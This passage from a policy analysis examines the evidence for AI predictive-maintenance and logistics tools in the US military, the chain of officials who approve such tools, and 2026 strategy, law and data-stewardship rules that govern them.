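Every service has put someone in charge, and three of the four have a plan. Of GAO's eight recommendations about measuring results, six were still open more than three years after the audit. The other two were both for the Navy. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had not updated GAO on theirs since 2024. Open recommendations are common in the department. GAO testified in 2026 that more than 150 of the nearly 200 recommendations from its recent work on readiness still needed action.

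Even the Navy's measures don't cover whether the parts that the tool flagged were about to fail. The Navy now tracks hours of scheduled and unscheduled maintenance per flying hour and the average time between failures, and its offices report on predictive maintenance every year. Those numbers could show whether a fleet is getting more reliable, but not whether the improvement came from good forecasts, a generous supply of spares or a new type of bearing.

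### A test on past A-10 data

The best American evidence on accuracy is the RAND study by Zhang and colleagues, which directly compared forecasts with what later broke. It examined the readiness spares package, the Air Force's kit of parts for a thirty-day deployment. An oversized kit wastes money and space, but a missing valve can ground an aircraft.

The Air Force fills these kits using the Aircraft Sustainability Model, which the Logistics Management Institute created in the 1970s, according to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024). The model predicts how many parts of each type will fail in thirty days. It compares this with the stock on hand to estimate a unit's shortages and how many aircraft they will ground. It then lists the parts to buy, starting with the one that adds the most aircraft availability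 per dollar.

According to Aerospace & Defense Technology, the failure prediction uses a Poisson distribution. This standard formula turns an average into a probability for each possible count. If a unit averages λ failures a month, the probability of exactly k failures is λᵏe⁻λ/k!. For example, if a pump fails twice a month on average and the unit has no spares, the unit will be short of two pumps on average. The first spare reduces the expected shortage by 0.86, the second by 0.59, the third by 0.32 and the fourth by only 0.14. If a valve costs the same and fails once every two months on average, its first spare reduces the expected shortage by 0.39, so the model would rank the purchases as two pumps, then a valve, then a third pump.

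This is a sensible way to choose spare parts, but it depends on having the right average failure rate. Suppose the pump actually fails four times a month on average and the unit has packed three. The model predicts an average shortage of 0.22 pumps, but the true average is 1.35, about six times as many.

In the A-10C test, machine learning's better forecasts also made the resulting kits much more cost-effective, but the old method came close once the researchers had updated it with data. This may be because, as in the pump example, the main problem was an outdated average, so updating it fixed most of the error and left only the rest for the more sophisticated model to correct.

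The study recommended that the Air Force extend the experiment to other aircraft part by part, and use AI only to predict failures. It recommended that the existing software still decide which parts go to which base, because splitting the failure records among dozens of depots and bases would leave too few in each for a model to learn from. It also concluded that AI was practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force had a better way to extract data from its maintenance systems. No unit took a kit chosen using the models to war, or even on exercise. The study is good evidence about accuracy on peacetime records and suggestive evidence about cost.

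### Forecasting what a deployment will do

The Pentagon's Readiness Decision Impact Model is meant to predict how decisions made now will affect future readiness. A senior official might ask, for example, how extending a squadron's deployment would affect its maintenance two years later. Gathering the information to answer that could take weeks, but the model is supposed to produce an answer in minutes, according to Military Times' *New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness* (2022).

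The tool draws on hundreds of databases across the department. Officials could already predict effects on readiness within the current budget year but had no algorithm for the knock-on effects in later years. Military Times reports that the tool looks three years ahead. It is intended for the senior leaders who decide where units go. The tool may not use machine learning. Defense One's *Data and DOD's pivot from 'fight tonight'* (2021), which reported on it sixteen months earlier, calls it a "database predictive modeling tool" that the Pentagon was developing with the Marine Corps.

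In December 2022 the Pentagon's readiness office planned to have a solid version of its model for aviation maintenance by the spring. Kimberly Jackson, the official in charge of force readiness, hoped the model would eventually inform every decision the department made. She wanted to extend it to training and to the effect of sexual harassment on a unit's cohesion, but admitted that training was a problem because its quality varies so much.

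The department does not appear to have published any check of the model's accuracy or reported what happened to the aviation version. A three-year forecast made in spring 2023 could not have been checked in full until spring 2026.

It is also hard to check whether a model correctly predicts the effect of a decision, because only the chosen option produces a result. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a squadron's aircraft will be mission capable in two years if it stays abroad, and 70% if it comes home on time. Leaders keep it abroad, and two years later the figure is 61%. That forecast was close, but leaders needed to know whether staying would lower readiness by ten points, and they can't check the 70% forecast because the squadron didn't come home on time. Jackson also expected leaders to plan ahead for the gaps the model predicts, which would make even a good forecast look wrong.

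RAND's *Risk Management of Strategic Readiness* found that the Defense Department has plenty of data and readiness reports but struggles to turn them into timely assessments, because it is unsure of the data's quality and lacks tools for analysis. It also found that nobody champions medium-term risks in policy debates. A model that used the same uncertain data would give leaders faster assessments, but they wouldn't necessarily be better.

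### The tools of 2025 and 2026

The Army's newest maintenance tool, its AI-Assisted Maintenance program, lets soldiers ask questions of digitised repair manuals, record faults for a supervisor to check, see which parts are in stock and contact a civilian expert by chat or video. Most of these functions do not involve forecasting. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* that about 4,000 users have given feedback, and that most of them asked for more equipment or changes to the procedures.

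Colonel Cory Armstead, who helps to run the effort, said that the developers at first simply put a publication and an AI model together, and got "a lot of hallucinations", or made-up answers. After several redesigns, the AI now searches the digitised manuals and takes its answers directly from them. This should help a good deal, but the Army has not given an error rate for either version. Even a 1% error rate would produce 200 wrong answers a week if 4,000 soldiers each asked five questions a week.

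The program also covers only 200 to 250 of about 7,500 manuals, or roughly 3%, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026). 商傳媒 adds that units lack enough devices to run the tool, and that the Army will keep training mechanics to use paper manuals, as its regulations require. According to the same report, 4,000 soldiers are testing the tool at the National Training Center in California, but Lawrence, who interviewed Armstead, describes them more loosely as people who have given feedback since the early trials.

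An Army official told Federal News Network that the tool was meant to relieve soldiers of mental and administrative work (*This AI tool could transform Army maintenance*, 2026). It would be easy enough to test this by timing repairs with and without the tool. Forecasting is planned for later. Armstead called it "the vision", and a separate Army program is working with vendors to predict repairs from sensor data and past performance.

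The Marine Corps has been trying out AI for aviation logistics as well. Defense.info's *Transforming Marine Aviation Sustainment* reports that the Corps' 2026 aviation plan divides the work into supply, predictive maintenance and operations, with data shared between them. Linking them makes sense, because a warning about a pump is much more useful if it also triggers the shipment of a new one. *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026) reports that the Corps is also testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre. No results seem to be public for either effort. The theatre tool will be especially hard to judge because there is only one Pacific theatre to learn from, whereas a fleet has thousands of pumps.

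The most established of these tools is the Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), which identifies aircraft parts at risk of failure. The software company C3 AI has helped develop it since 2020, and it runs on the Air Force's own cloud service. The most impressive figures for C3 AI's technology come from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial products into the armed forces. DIU credits the company's predictive-maintenance product with cutting unscheduled maintenance on high-priority Air Force aircraft subsystems by 40%, and reports that the Army recorded 24% fewer severe malfunctions in flight.

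These figures are unaudited, and DIU had sponsored the product. The "high-priority" components may also have improved partly by chance. Air Force officials told GAO that they chose components partly by how much they kept aircraft grounded, and components chosen that way tend to improve without any intervention. If a hundred components all fail ten times a year on average and differ only by luck, the worst ten in any one year will have about sixteen failures each. The next year they will have about ten, a fall of more than a third, with or without the software. Real components do differ, so luck would not explain all of a 40% improvement. To find out how much it does explain, the Air Force would have to track equally bad components maintained without the software.

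DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August that the Air Force was still in the early stages of experimenting with AI for maintenance and supply. Since the service's main tool dates from 2020, this suggests that most of its fleets do not yet depend on that tool.

### Accuracy, savings and readiness

A tool can forecast accurately without saving money, and it can save money without making more aircraft able to fly.

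GAO's audit cites an airline's claim that more than 95% of its predictive-maintenance prompts were valid, but none of the services gave GAO a comparable figure. The airline's figure measures only precision, so a tool that issued prompts only when a part was about to fail could easily reach 95% and still miss nearly all other faults. For American military aircraft, the public evidence on accuracy consists mainly of RAND's test on old A-10 records and the Army's mixed results with gear sensors.

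There is more evidence of savings, although almost all of it comes from the people running the programs. Saving hours also does not always save money. The services normally use maintenance hours to decide how many mechanics a unit needs, so a unit that saves hours could lose people. To prevent this, the Army exempted the transport company in Hawaii from cuts, and its mechanics spent the 6,100 hours on other work. This was probably the right decision, given the backlogs, but it means the Army gained labour without reducing its wage bill.

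The case that the tools improve readiness is the weakest. The Marine Corps reported that availability of its amphibious assault vehicles rose by 6% in 18 months, while maintenance hours fell by 69%. If both figures are right, a large cut in maintenance work produced a fairly small gain in usable vehicles. One likely reason is that vehicles also wait for parts, and spare workshop time does not shorten that wait.

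The Air Force selected components of the KC-135 tanker for predictive maintenance partly because it had enough spares for them, but three years later the replacements had run out. Replacing parts early can cause shortages, because a unit requests the new part before it has a broken one to send for repair. The Rapid Sustainment Office, which now leads predictive maintenance for the Air Force, had no authority in 2022 to increase the supply of spares.

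The Air Force's fleet-wide mission capable rates have not improved either. They fell again in fiscal year 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the B-1, one of the aircraft the service had singled out for predictive maintenance, was available less than half the time. The ageing bomber might have done even worse without the forecasts, so this doesn't show that they failed. But saving a few million dollars on ten B-1s evidently doesn't guarantee that most of the fleet can fly. The head of Air Combat Command seems to think the bottleneck is parts. In the magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Challenges to Aircraft Readiness*, he said that he would spend the first dollar of any new money on spares and support, and warned that even this would not be a quick fix.

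## Who approves a tool for use?

Suppose the Army wants software that forecasts which helicopter gearboxes will fail and how many replacements a depot should order. Before a squadron acts on a forecast, people in at least five roles must each make a different decision. Only the testers directly check whether the forecasts are right.

| Step | Who decides | What approval means | What it does not establish |
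|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and funding | The headquarters that needs the tool, then budget officials and Congress | The need is real and worth the money | That any model can meet the need |
| Acquisition | An acquisition official approves the program and a contracting officer signs the contract | The purchase is lawful and its terms are acceptable | That the product works on this unit's aircraft |
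| Testing | The service's test authority | The evidence supports using the tool under stated conditions | That it will work under other conditions, or next year |
| Security | The authorizing official | The risk of running the software on a particular network is acceptable | That the forecasts are accurate |
| Reliance | The mission owner | The unit will act on the forecasts | That they are accurate, which the commander must take from the testers |

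### The need, the contract and the test

The headquarters that needs the tool first writes a requirement. Who approves that document depends on the service and the cost, and budget staff must then find money that Congress has appropriated for the purpose. Testers can fail a bad model only if the requirement sets measurable targets, such as catching 75% of failures within thirty days and flagging no more than 5% of healthy parts. A requirement only for "better availability" gives them nothing to measure the model against.

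A program manager then runs the purchase, and a contracting officer signs the contract, which commits the government to pay on agreed terms. Some of those terms affect the tool's accuracy for years, such as whether the vendor must warn the Army before it changes the model. There is little common guidance on them. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) cites a 2023 GAO finding that the department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. The Air Force wrote a detailed guidebook with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it isn't binding and program offices follow it inconsistently. In the Army, AI tools tend to be components of larger programs, so the office that manages a helicopter would probably shape the contract and tests for the helicopter's forecasting tool. In a separate review, GAO found that the department was not prepared to collect lessons from its AI purchases,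 including useful contract terms on data rights and testing, because its policy did not require it to.

Testing comes closest to answering what a squadron commander wants to know. According to Courtney, the department's test manual requires the government to test a model on data independent of the contractor's training data. Testers are beginning to present their conclusions as an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. So a case built on peacetime flying in Kentucky, for example, does not cover a deployment to a desert.

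Each service also decides how much evidence is enough. Suppose a test set contains 20 real failures and the model catches 16. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, but with so few failures the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92% (the 95% confidence interval). If the model caught 160 of 200 failures, the range would narrow to between 74% and 85%. One service could accept the smaller test while another required the larger one, and both would report 80% sensitivity.

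Courtney's example is a maintenance model that the Air Force has certified for aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Some repetition is sensible, because ships' turbines differ from jet engines. But the Navy might also have to reformat its data before testing could begin, since the services label their records differently.

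### Why a secure tool can still be wrong

The authorizing official's decision is called an authority to operate, or ATO. The official considers, for example, who can log in, how the software encrypts data and whether it contains known flaws, then accepts or refuses the remaining risk.

Security approval has little to do with accuracy. If a programmer replaced the gearbox model with a random number generator but kept the same server, login and user log, the security assessors would find the same risks and the authorizing official would have the same grounds for approval, even though the forecasts would be worthless. An excellent model could also fail its security review because the vendor built it with an outdated piece of code.

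Security protects accuracy against sabotage. An intruder who could edit the repair records might train the model to classify cracked gearboxes as healthy. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a department-wide AI security policy that covers this kind of "data poisoning", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But a mechanic who enters the same false record by mistake has a valid login and breaks no security rule.

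The ATO is also slow. Courtney puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in all three of the services he studied. The Army must also assess computers in the field separately, because approval for its office network does not automatically cover them. Congress and the department are both trying to shorten the wait. The same act sets mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who handle cloud-hosted software. On 23 October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper to speed up the accreditation of vendors' software. It plans to use frontier AI models, the most capable available, for the security tests (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The Pentagon's chief information officer has also issued procedures for writing software with AI's help, in effect since 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted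 software development*).

Another remedy is reciprocity, in which one official accepts a security approval that another has already given. This works fairly well for security because the same code has much the same flaws wherever it runs. It would be a mistake to treat accuracy the same way, because a model's error rates depend on the aircraft, the climate and local record-keeping habits, which can differ between sites.

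The mission owner decides last, and no general rule seems to require a separate signature for that decision. A commander might order in writing that every flagged gearbox be replaced, or the mechanics might just get used to replacing them. Yet this is the only decision that takes account of local facts, such as how many spares are on the shelf and what the squadron has to fly next week. To make it well, the commander needs the test results for similar aircraft, and a notice that the software is authorised for the network doesn't replace them.

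### The review for autonomous weapons

The department's most senior AI review applies to autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists who takes part. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development. Before deployment, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, and since the fiscal 2026 act the department must tell Congress within 30 days.

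The directive does not cover parts-forecasting tools, even those that order gearboxes without human approval. It applies to weapons that can select and attack targets, and it protects human judgement over the use of force. Ammunition planning is slightly closer to its scope, because a forecast can affect which missiles a ship receives and therefore what its captain can later fire, but the captain still chooses the target. If one software platform includes both targeting and spares forecasting, the directive could apply only to the targeting function.

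The directive's scope is disputed, however. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update. The White House ordered an update by 3 September 2026, but the department does not appear to have published it. A new definition could extend the directive to more weapons, but covering a gearbox forecast would require changing the directive's whole subject.

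### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" force and launched seven "pace-setting projects". Three are for warfighting, two for intelligence and two for the department's general work. None is specifically about maintenance or supply, but each service, combatant command and agency also had to choose at least three follow-on projects of its own, which could include logistics.

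The strategy's list of "blockers" includes three of the five approval steps in the table: contracting, testing and ATOs. It also includes barriers to data sharing, and separate orders in the memorandum open up the department's data. To clear the blockers, the under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, in a speech that month, described the board as a "SWAT team" that could take unresolved problems to the Deputy Secretary.

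A non-statutory requirement is one the department imposed on itself. On a plain reading, the board could excuse the gearbox tool from the test manual's requirement for independent data, or from a service's internal rule about sample sizes. It could not waive an act of Congress, such as the readiness-reporting law or the new rules on assessing AI. A presidential memorandum isn't a statute, but a board inside the department presumably can't set aside an order from the President.

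This power probably matters more for a small logistics tool than for a fighter jet. Congress requires operational testing of the largest weapon programs by law, so the board can't waive it. Most of the checks on a small forecasting tool come from the department's own manuals and instructions, so the board could remove nearly every requirement between the vendor and the squadron except basic security and spending law. The board also works case by case. Courtney points out that it deals with obstacles after they arise and does not create a standing process for one service to accept another's model.

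The strategy's best-known target is to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. The department is to make this a "primary procurement criterion" for models. The target is aimed at the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents, so it would not require the Army to replace its gearbox model every month. It would affect a maintenance assistant that uses a general-purpose model to search manuals or summarise a forecast for a commander. Each new version of that model could change the summaries even if the forecast stayed the same.

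A 30-day target conflicts with a security process that takes three to six months, and early evidence suggests that the process is still delaying tools beyond the target. In January Secretary Hegseth promised that Grok, xAI's model, would join the department's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, later that month. Grok and ChatGPT joined on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Grok's seven-month delay is an imperfect test of the target, because bringing in a new vendor is harder than updating a model from one already on the network.

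### What remains of the 2020 principles

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Several fit a gearbox forecast well. "Traceable" means that engineers can see which data and methods went into the model. "Reliable" requires testing for defined uses throughout the tool's life, and "governable" means that people can switch the tool off if it does something unintended. Even "equitable", which concerns unintended bias, could apply to a model that does badly for remote units because their records are sparse.

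The principles have only ever been policy, adopted by a Secretary of Defense in a memorandum, so a later Secretary can change them the same way. The January strategy neither mentions nor repeals them, but it orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with its own instructions. Hegseth went further in his speech, announcing that "gone are the days of equitable AI" and that responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful" AI, used securely and within the law. The strategy makes objectivity a second primary criterion for buying models, alongside the speed of updates. Political objectivity is irrelevant to a gearbox model, and accuracy at the task is not listed as a primary criterion.

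Most of the 2020 list of ethical principles formally remains in place. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still described Responsible AI as the department's way of putting the principles into practice. The fiscal 2026 act also gives them some legal basis by requiring a new assessment framework to cover compliance with "ethical principles", which the Congressional Research Service takes to mean the department's own. But the act doesn't name the 2020 list, so a rewritten list might satisfy it.

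The department is short of staff to apply the principles. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post on the same GAO report. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The department agreed with GAO that it should give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

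GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, the six priority areas through which the department applies the principles. Ten cases can't represent the 378 the department had counted by February. But GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before the strategy came out, so the principles were already weak in practice when Hegseth began to revise them.

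### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the President issued on 5 June, replaced an earlier memorandum on AI in national security and set four aims: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. "Adaptation" means using commercial or open-source AI wherever suitable. "Adoption" means getting the most advanced models to staff "without delay", and the memorandum gave the department 120 days to update its purchasing procedures accordingly.

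The memorandum's assurance aim is useful to a squadron that uses AI to find worn gearboxes, even though its wording is general. It requires AI to be reliable, meaning that it performs as required under given conditions, and robust, which includes performing outside the intended conditions. A forecasting tool that worked only in peacetime would probably not qualify as robust. The government must also ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Army enforced this for maintenance software, a vendor could no longer quietly change a model so that its old threshold missed worn gearboxes.

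The accountability aim is narrower than it sounds. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for "these obligations", and the obligations just before that phrase concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The passage does not cover a commander's decision to ground a squadron because of a bad forecast.

It is also uncertain how much of the detailed policy under the memorandum will apply to logistics. The White House ordered rules for AI in "national security systems" within 90 days. Under US information-security law, a system can qualify by being critical to the direct fulfilment of a military mission, but routine business applications, such as logistics, are excluded from that test. A classified tool that plans wartime fuel supplies would probably qualify on other grounds, but a depot's ordering tool might not.

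The memorandum required the Secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies concerned to produce a joint strategy for managing AI risk and submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October. They may have done both without the public knowing, because the memorandum requires submission to White House officials before publication and allows for classified methods.

### Section 1533

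Congress took a different route from the strategy when it enacted section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, three weeks before Hegseth signed his memorandum. The section requires a common way of assessing AI across the department. Its text, reproduced as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, creates a "cross-functional team" under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, with members from the services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and several Pentagon offices. The team must write performance standards, testing procedures and documentation rules, and set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use. It must also develop a process for approving individual uses of AI, which the last step of the present chain lacks.

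| Deadline | What must happen | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The department sets up the team | Deadline passed; no public announcement found |
| 1 January 2027 | The Secretary designates functional leads | Not yet due; the act itself names only the CDAO's head, for business systems |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes the assessment framework and governance structure | Not yet due |
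| 1 January 2028 | The department finishes assessing major AI systems | Not yet due |

The department may have met the first deadline without announcing it. The act requires it to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, but not to tell the public. The team closes at the end of 2030, and the Secretary must choose a successor by June of that year.

A functional lead is an organisation that leads the department's AI work in one area. When choosing leads, the Secretary must consider their expertise and ability to set assessment standards. A lead for logistics could therefore settle questions that each service now answers alone, such as how many observed failures a test needs, but the department does not appear to have named such a lead.

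The department may already have a lead by default, however. The act makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer the lead for the department's "business systems" but does not define the term. Another part of US law has long defined a "defense business system" to include logistics systems and training and readiness systems. If the same meaning applies here, that officer already leads on most of the tools in question. If the term covers only systems such as payroll and contracts, the tools have no lead. The Secretary could settle the question by 1 January with a one-line designation.

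### A dashboard and a depot tool

The department must assess only "major" AI systems, and a system has to pass three tests to count as one.

Under the act's first test, the AI must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that has a formal "high-impact" security rating or whose compromise would have a "serious adverse effect" on operations, assets or people. The latter condition is easier to meet, because the federal standard for security ratings uses "serious" harm to define a moderate-impact system and "severe or catastrophic" harm to define a high-impact one. The second test requires at least 500 users in the department each year. The third requires the AI to support either military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, including business operations. The act exempts systems used only for research or testing.

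A dashboard that uses machine learning to predict unit readiness and has 2,000 users easily passes the user test, and it supports military planning. If it is integrated with the department's readiness reporting system, it very likely passes the first test too, because an enemy who broke in could learn which units were unfit to fight. It would then be a major system, and the department would have to assess it by January 2028. A dashboard that only displayed the current ratings would not be a major system, because it would contain no AI.

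A depot tool that forecasts demand for spares might have 60 users. It would pass two of the tests, because it supports business operations and feeds the ordering system, so a compromise could plausibly do serious harm. It would fail the third because it has too few users. If each of the 60 planners controls $10 million of orders a year, the tool influences $600 million of spending, and a forecast 5% too high would waste up to $30 million. The user test does not measure the money at stake, and many of the dashboard's 2,000 users may look at it once a month without basing any decision on it.

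The count also depends on what a "user" is, which the act doesn't define. If the depot's forecasts appear on the screens of 3,000 supply clerks, somebody could argue that the clerks use the tool. How the tool is bought could also change the count. If ten depots with 60 planners each share one system, it has 600 users, but if each depot buys its own version, each version has only 60 and falls below the floor.

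Basumallik and colleagues criticise the floor on similar grounds, noting that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The law still partly covers the depot tool, since the team must also write a framework for AI models the department currently uses and guidelines for future ones. The department may choose to apply these to the depot, but it has no duty to carry out an assessment by a particular date. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for stronger safeguards in the fiscal 2027 act, which would be an obvious place to add a spending threshold.

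### Speed and assurance

The strategy describes military AI as a race and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for small teams to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and improve it faster than an enemy can adapt. In logistics, the services' twenty-year delay in adopting predictive maintenance gives the argument for speed some support.

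Approving a tool quickly can also lower the expected cost. In the earlier example of 1,000 parts, a working tool cut the cost of a thirty-day period from 200 units to 105, so each month of delay forgoes a saving of 95. A useless tool that flagged 49 healthy parts and caught no failures would raise the cost to 249, a loss of 49. If the alternative is to wait for parts to break, the squadron should start using an untested tool unless the chance that it is useless is above 95/144, or about 66%.

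But most squadrons don't wait for important parts to break. If replacing parts at fixed intervals would have cost 140, a good tool saves only 35 a month and a useless one loses 109. A 24% chance that the tool is useless is now enough to justify waiting for the test. Neither calculation includes the risk of a crash, which would lower the threshold. So the case for approving a tool quickly is strong where it adds a warning to existing practice, and much weaker where it replaces a maintenance schedule that already works.

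Quick feedback is also harder to get in maintenance than in most uses of AI. A soldier can tell within minutes that a chatbot has cited the wrong manual, but a thirty-day failure forecast takes thirty days to check, and replacing the part early may prevent anyone from learning whether it would have failed. The strategy tells the CDAO to judge tools by usage and mission impact. Usage is far easier to count, but a tool could score well on usage while raising too many flags. Waivers also would not have fixed the main causes of the twenty-year delay, such as divided responsibility and missing equipment.

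Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue for assurance while agreeing that the barriers the department removed were long overdue for removal. They criticise the department for not building up the capacity to evaluate what it was now free to buy. On 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, with no matching growth in evaluation. General-purpose models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before deployment is a poor guide to the version in use six months later. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its pace-setting projects and had made no statement about their status by August.

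The best argument from supporters of testing is that skipping tests can slow adoption. If nobody has identified where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. The Army's false gearbox alarms and the faulty prompts aboard the USS Mason support this argument.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but newer models have replaced the ones tested. A maintenance assistant that searches the actual manual also has an easier task than a model answering from memory. Their account of Memorandum 11 is too harsh in places. They write that it requires new models within a month, but the 30-day target comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text. They are right that the memorandum directs no funding to assurance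 and names no single office to run it, but it does assign particular officials to write the testing methods.

One good test may not be enough for a narrow model such as a gearbox forecaster, because drift can make even an unchanged model less accurate. A defender of the strategy could argue that most of this critique concerns chatbots and targeting, and that perhaps one test is enough for a narrow model. Kane and Chaudhry themselves contrast general-purpose models with the narrow ones the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed.

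Courtney proposes a certification route with several tiers, which would let the department approve some tools quickly and examine others more carefully. A tool that orders cabin filters might need only a brief check on old records, because a mistake would waste only a few filters. A tool that lets mechanics keep a helicopter gearbox in service past its normal replacement date should face something like the 200-failure test. Section 1533 already requires the cross-functional team to set assessment levels by risk, but the framework isn't due until June 2027. Until then, each service can keep setting its own standard of evidence, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive that standard.

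## Who answers for the data?

Every test of a forecasting tool compares its forecasts with records, so bad records can let a poor tool pass or make a good one fail. The Pentagon's *Data Stewardship Guidebook* of October 2021 divides responsibility for records among five roles, and the Army has since matched each role to one of its own posts.

| Role in the guidebook | What that person decides | Army post | Who appoints them |
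|---|---|---|---|
| Component chief data officer | Data policy and standards for a whole service or agency | Chief data and analytics officer | Senior Army leaders |
| Data officer | How to govern data across a broad area of work, such as business or warfighting | Mission area data officer | The chief data and analytics officer, from names that the head of the area puts forward |
| Data steward | Definitions, quality requirements and access rules for one domain | Data steward | The mission area data officer |
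| Data manager | How to apply those rules to particular data | Functional data manager | The data steward |
| Data custodian | How to store the data and run the system, within the steward's rules | System owner | Nobody; the duty comes with the system |

The guidebook presents these roles as best practices for people in existing posts to carry out, and it sets no timeline. A service could agree with all of it and still, years later, have nobody to contact with questions about a column of engine-hour data.

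The U.S. Army's *Army Data Stewardship Roles and Responsibilities (Fiscal Year 2024)* (2024) was much firmer. When a mission area data officer left, the head of the area had 30 days to nominate a successor, and the Army's chief data and analytics officer then had two weeks to appoint one. Mission area data officers appointed stewards, and stewards appointed functional data managers, both in writing. Every appointment had to be reviewed at least once a year, and all three levels had to send the chief data and analytics officer a quarterly performance report. The Army had already set out a "chain of responsibility" for data in July 2022, according to INFORMS (2026), but the new version was far more detailed. David Markowitz, the chief data and analytics officer, told Breaking Defense (2024) that a central aim was a "better feedback loop" between the people who produce data and those who use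 them.

The 2024 memorandum also told stewards to "identify and manage the use and application" of their data, including for AI and machine learning. If a vendor wanted to train a gearbox model on Army repair records, the steward was therefore supposed to know, and could object if, for instance, mechanics had rarely filled in one of the fields before 2019.

### What the Army dropped in 2025

The U.S. Army's *Army Data Stewardship Roles and Responsibilities (Fiscal Year 2025)* (2025) replaced that memorandum after about a year, on 28 April 2025, and appears to still be in force. It keeps the chain of appointments but leaves out many of the duties.

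| Duty | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the use of data in AI | Steward | None of the listed duties mentions AI; functional data managers still "direct and record" uses of the data |
| Written appointment and annual review | Mission area data officers, stewards and functional data managers | Mission area data officers only |
| Quarterly reports | The same three levels, plus commands' own data officers | Mission area data officers and the data officers of major commands |
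| Ask users of the data for feedback | Functional data manager | Dropped |
| Check that data from contractors meet contract terms | Steward and functional data manager | Dropped |
| Ensure data quality | Steward, functional data manager and system owner | System owner; the steward sets the requirements |

The Army may have moved some of these duties elsewhere, since the 2025 memorandum lists a draft Army guidebook on stewardship among its references. The 2024 list was also so long that an official with a full-time job in supply or personnel could hardly have done all of it. Still, the duty to collect users' feedback served Markowitz's feedback loop better than anything else in the old memorandum.

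Making the system owner alone responsible for data quality is a more awkward change. It is an improvement on giving three people the same duty, because each can assume that another is doing it. But the system owner's office runs software. It can block an impossible value, such as a negative number of engine hours, but it cannot tell whether a plausible value is correct.

Stewards regained some control over AI five months later, under the U.S. Army's *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* (2025). Vantage is the Army's main platform for business and readiness data. The order requires a steward to approve any data product that an official nominates for AI use there. A data product is roughly a cleaned and documented data set that others can use. A steward can therefore refuse to approve the repair records for AI use. Once the product is in Vantage, however, the order does not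 require the steward's separate approval for each model trained on it.

### The hours on a bulldozer

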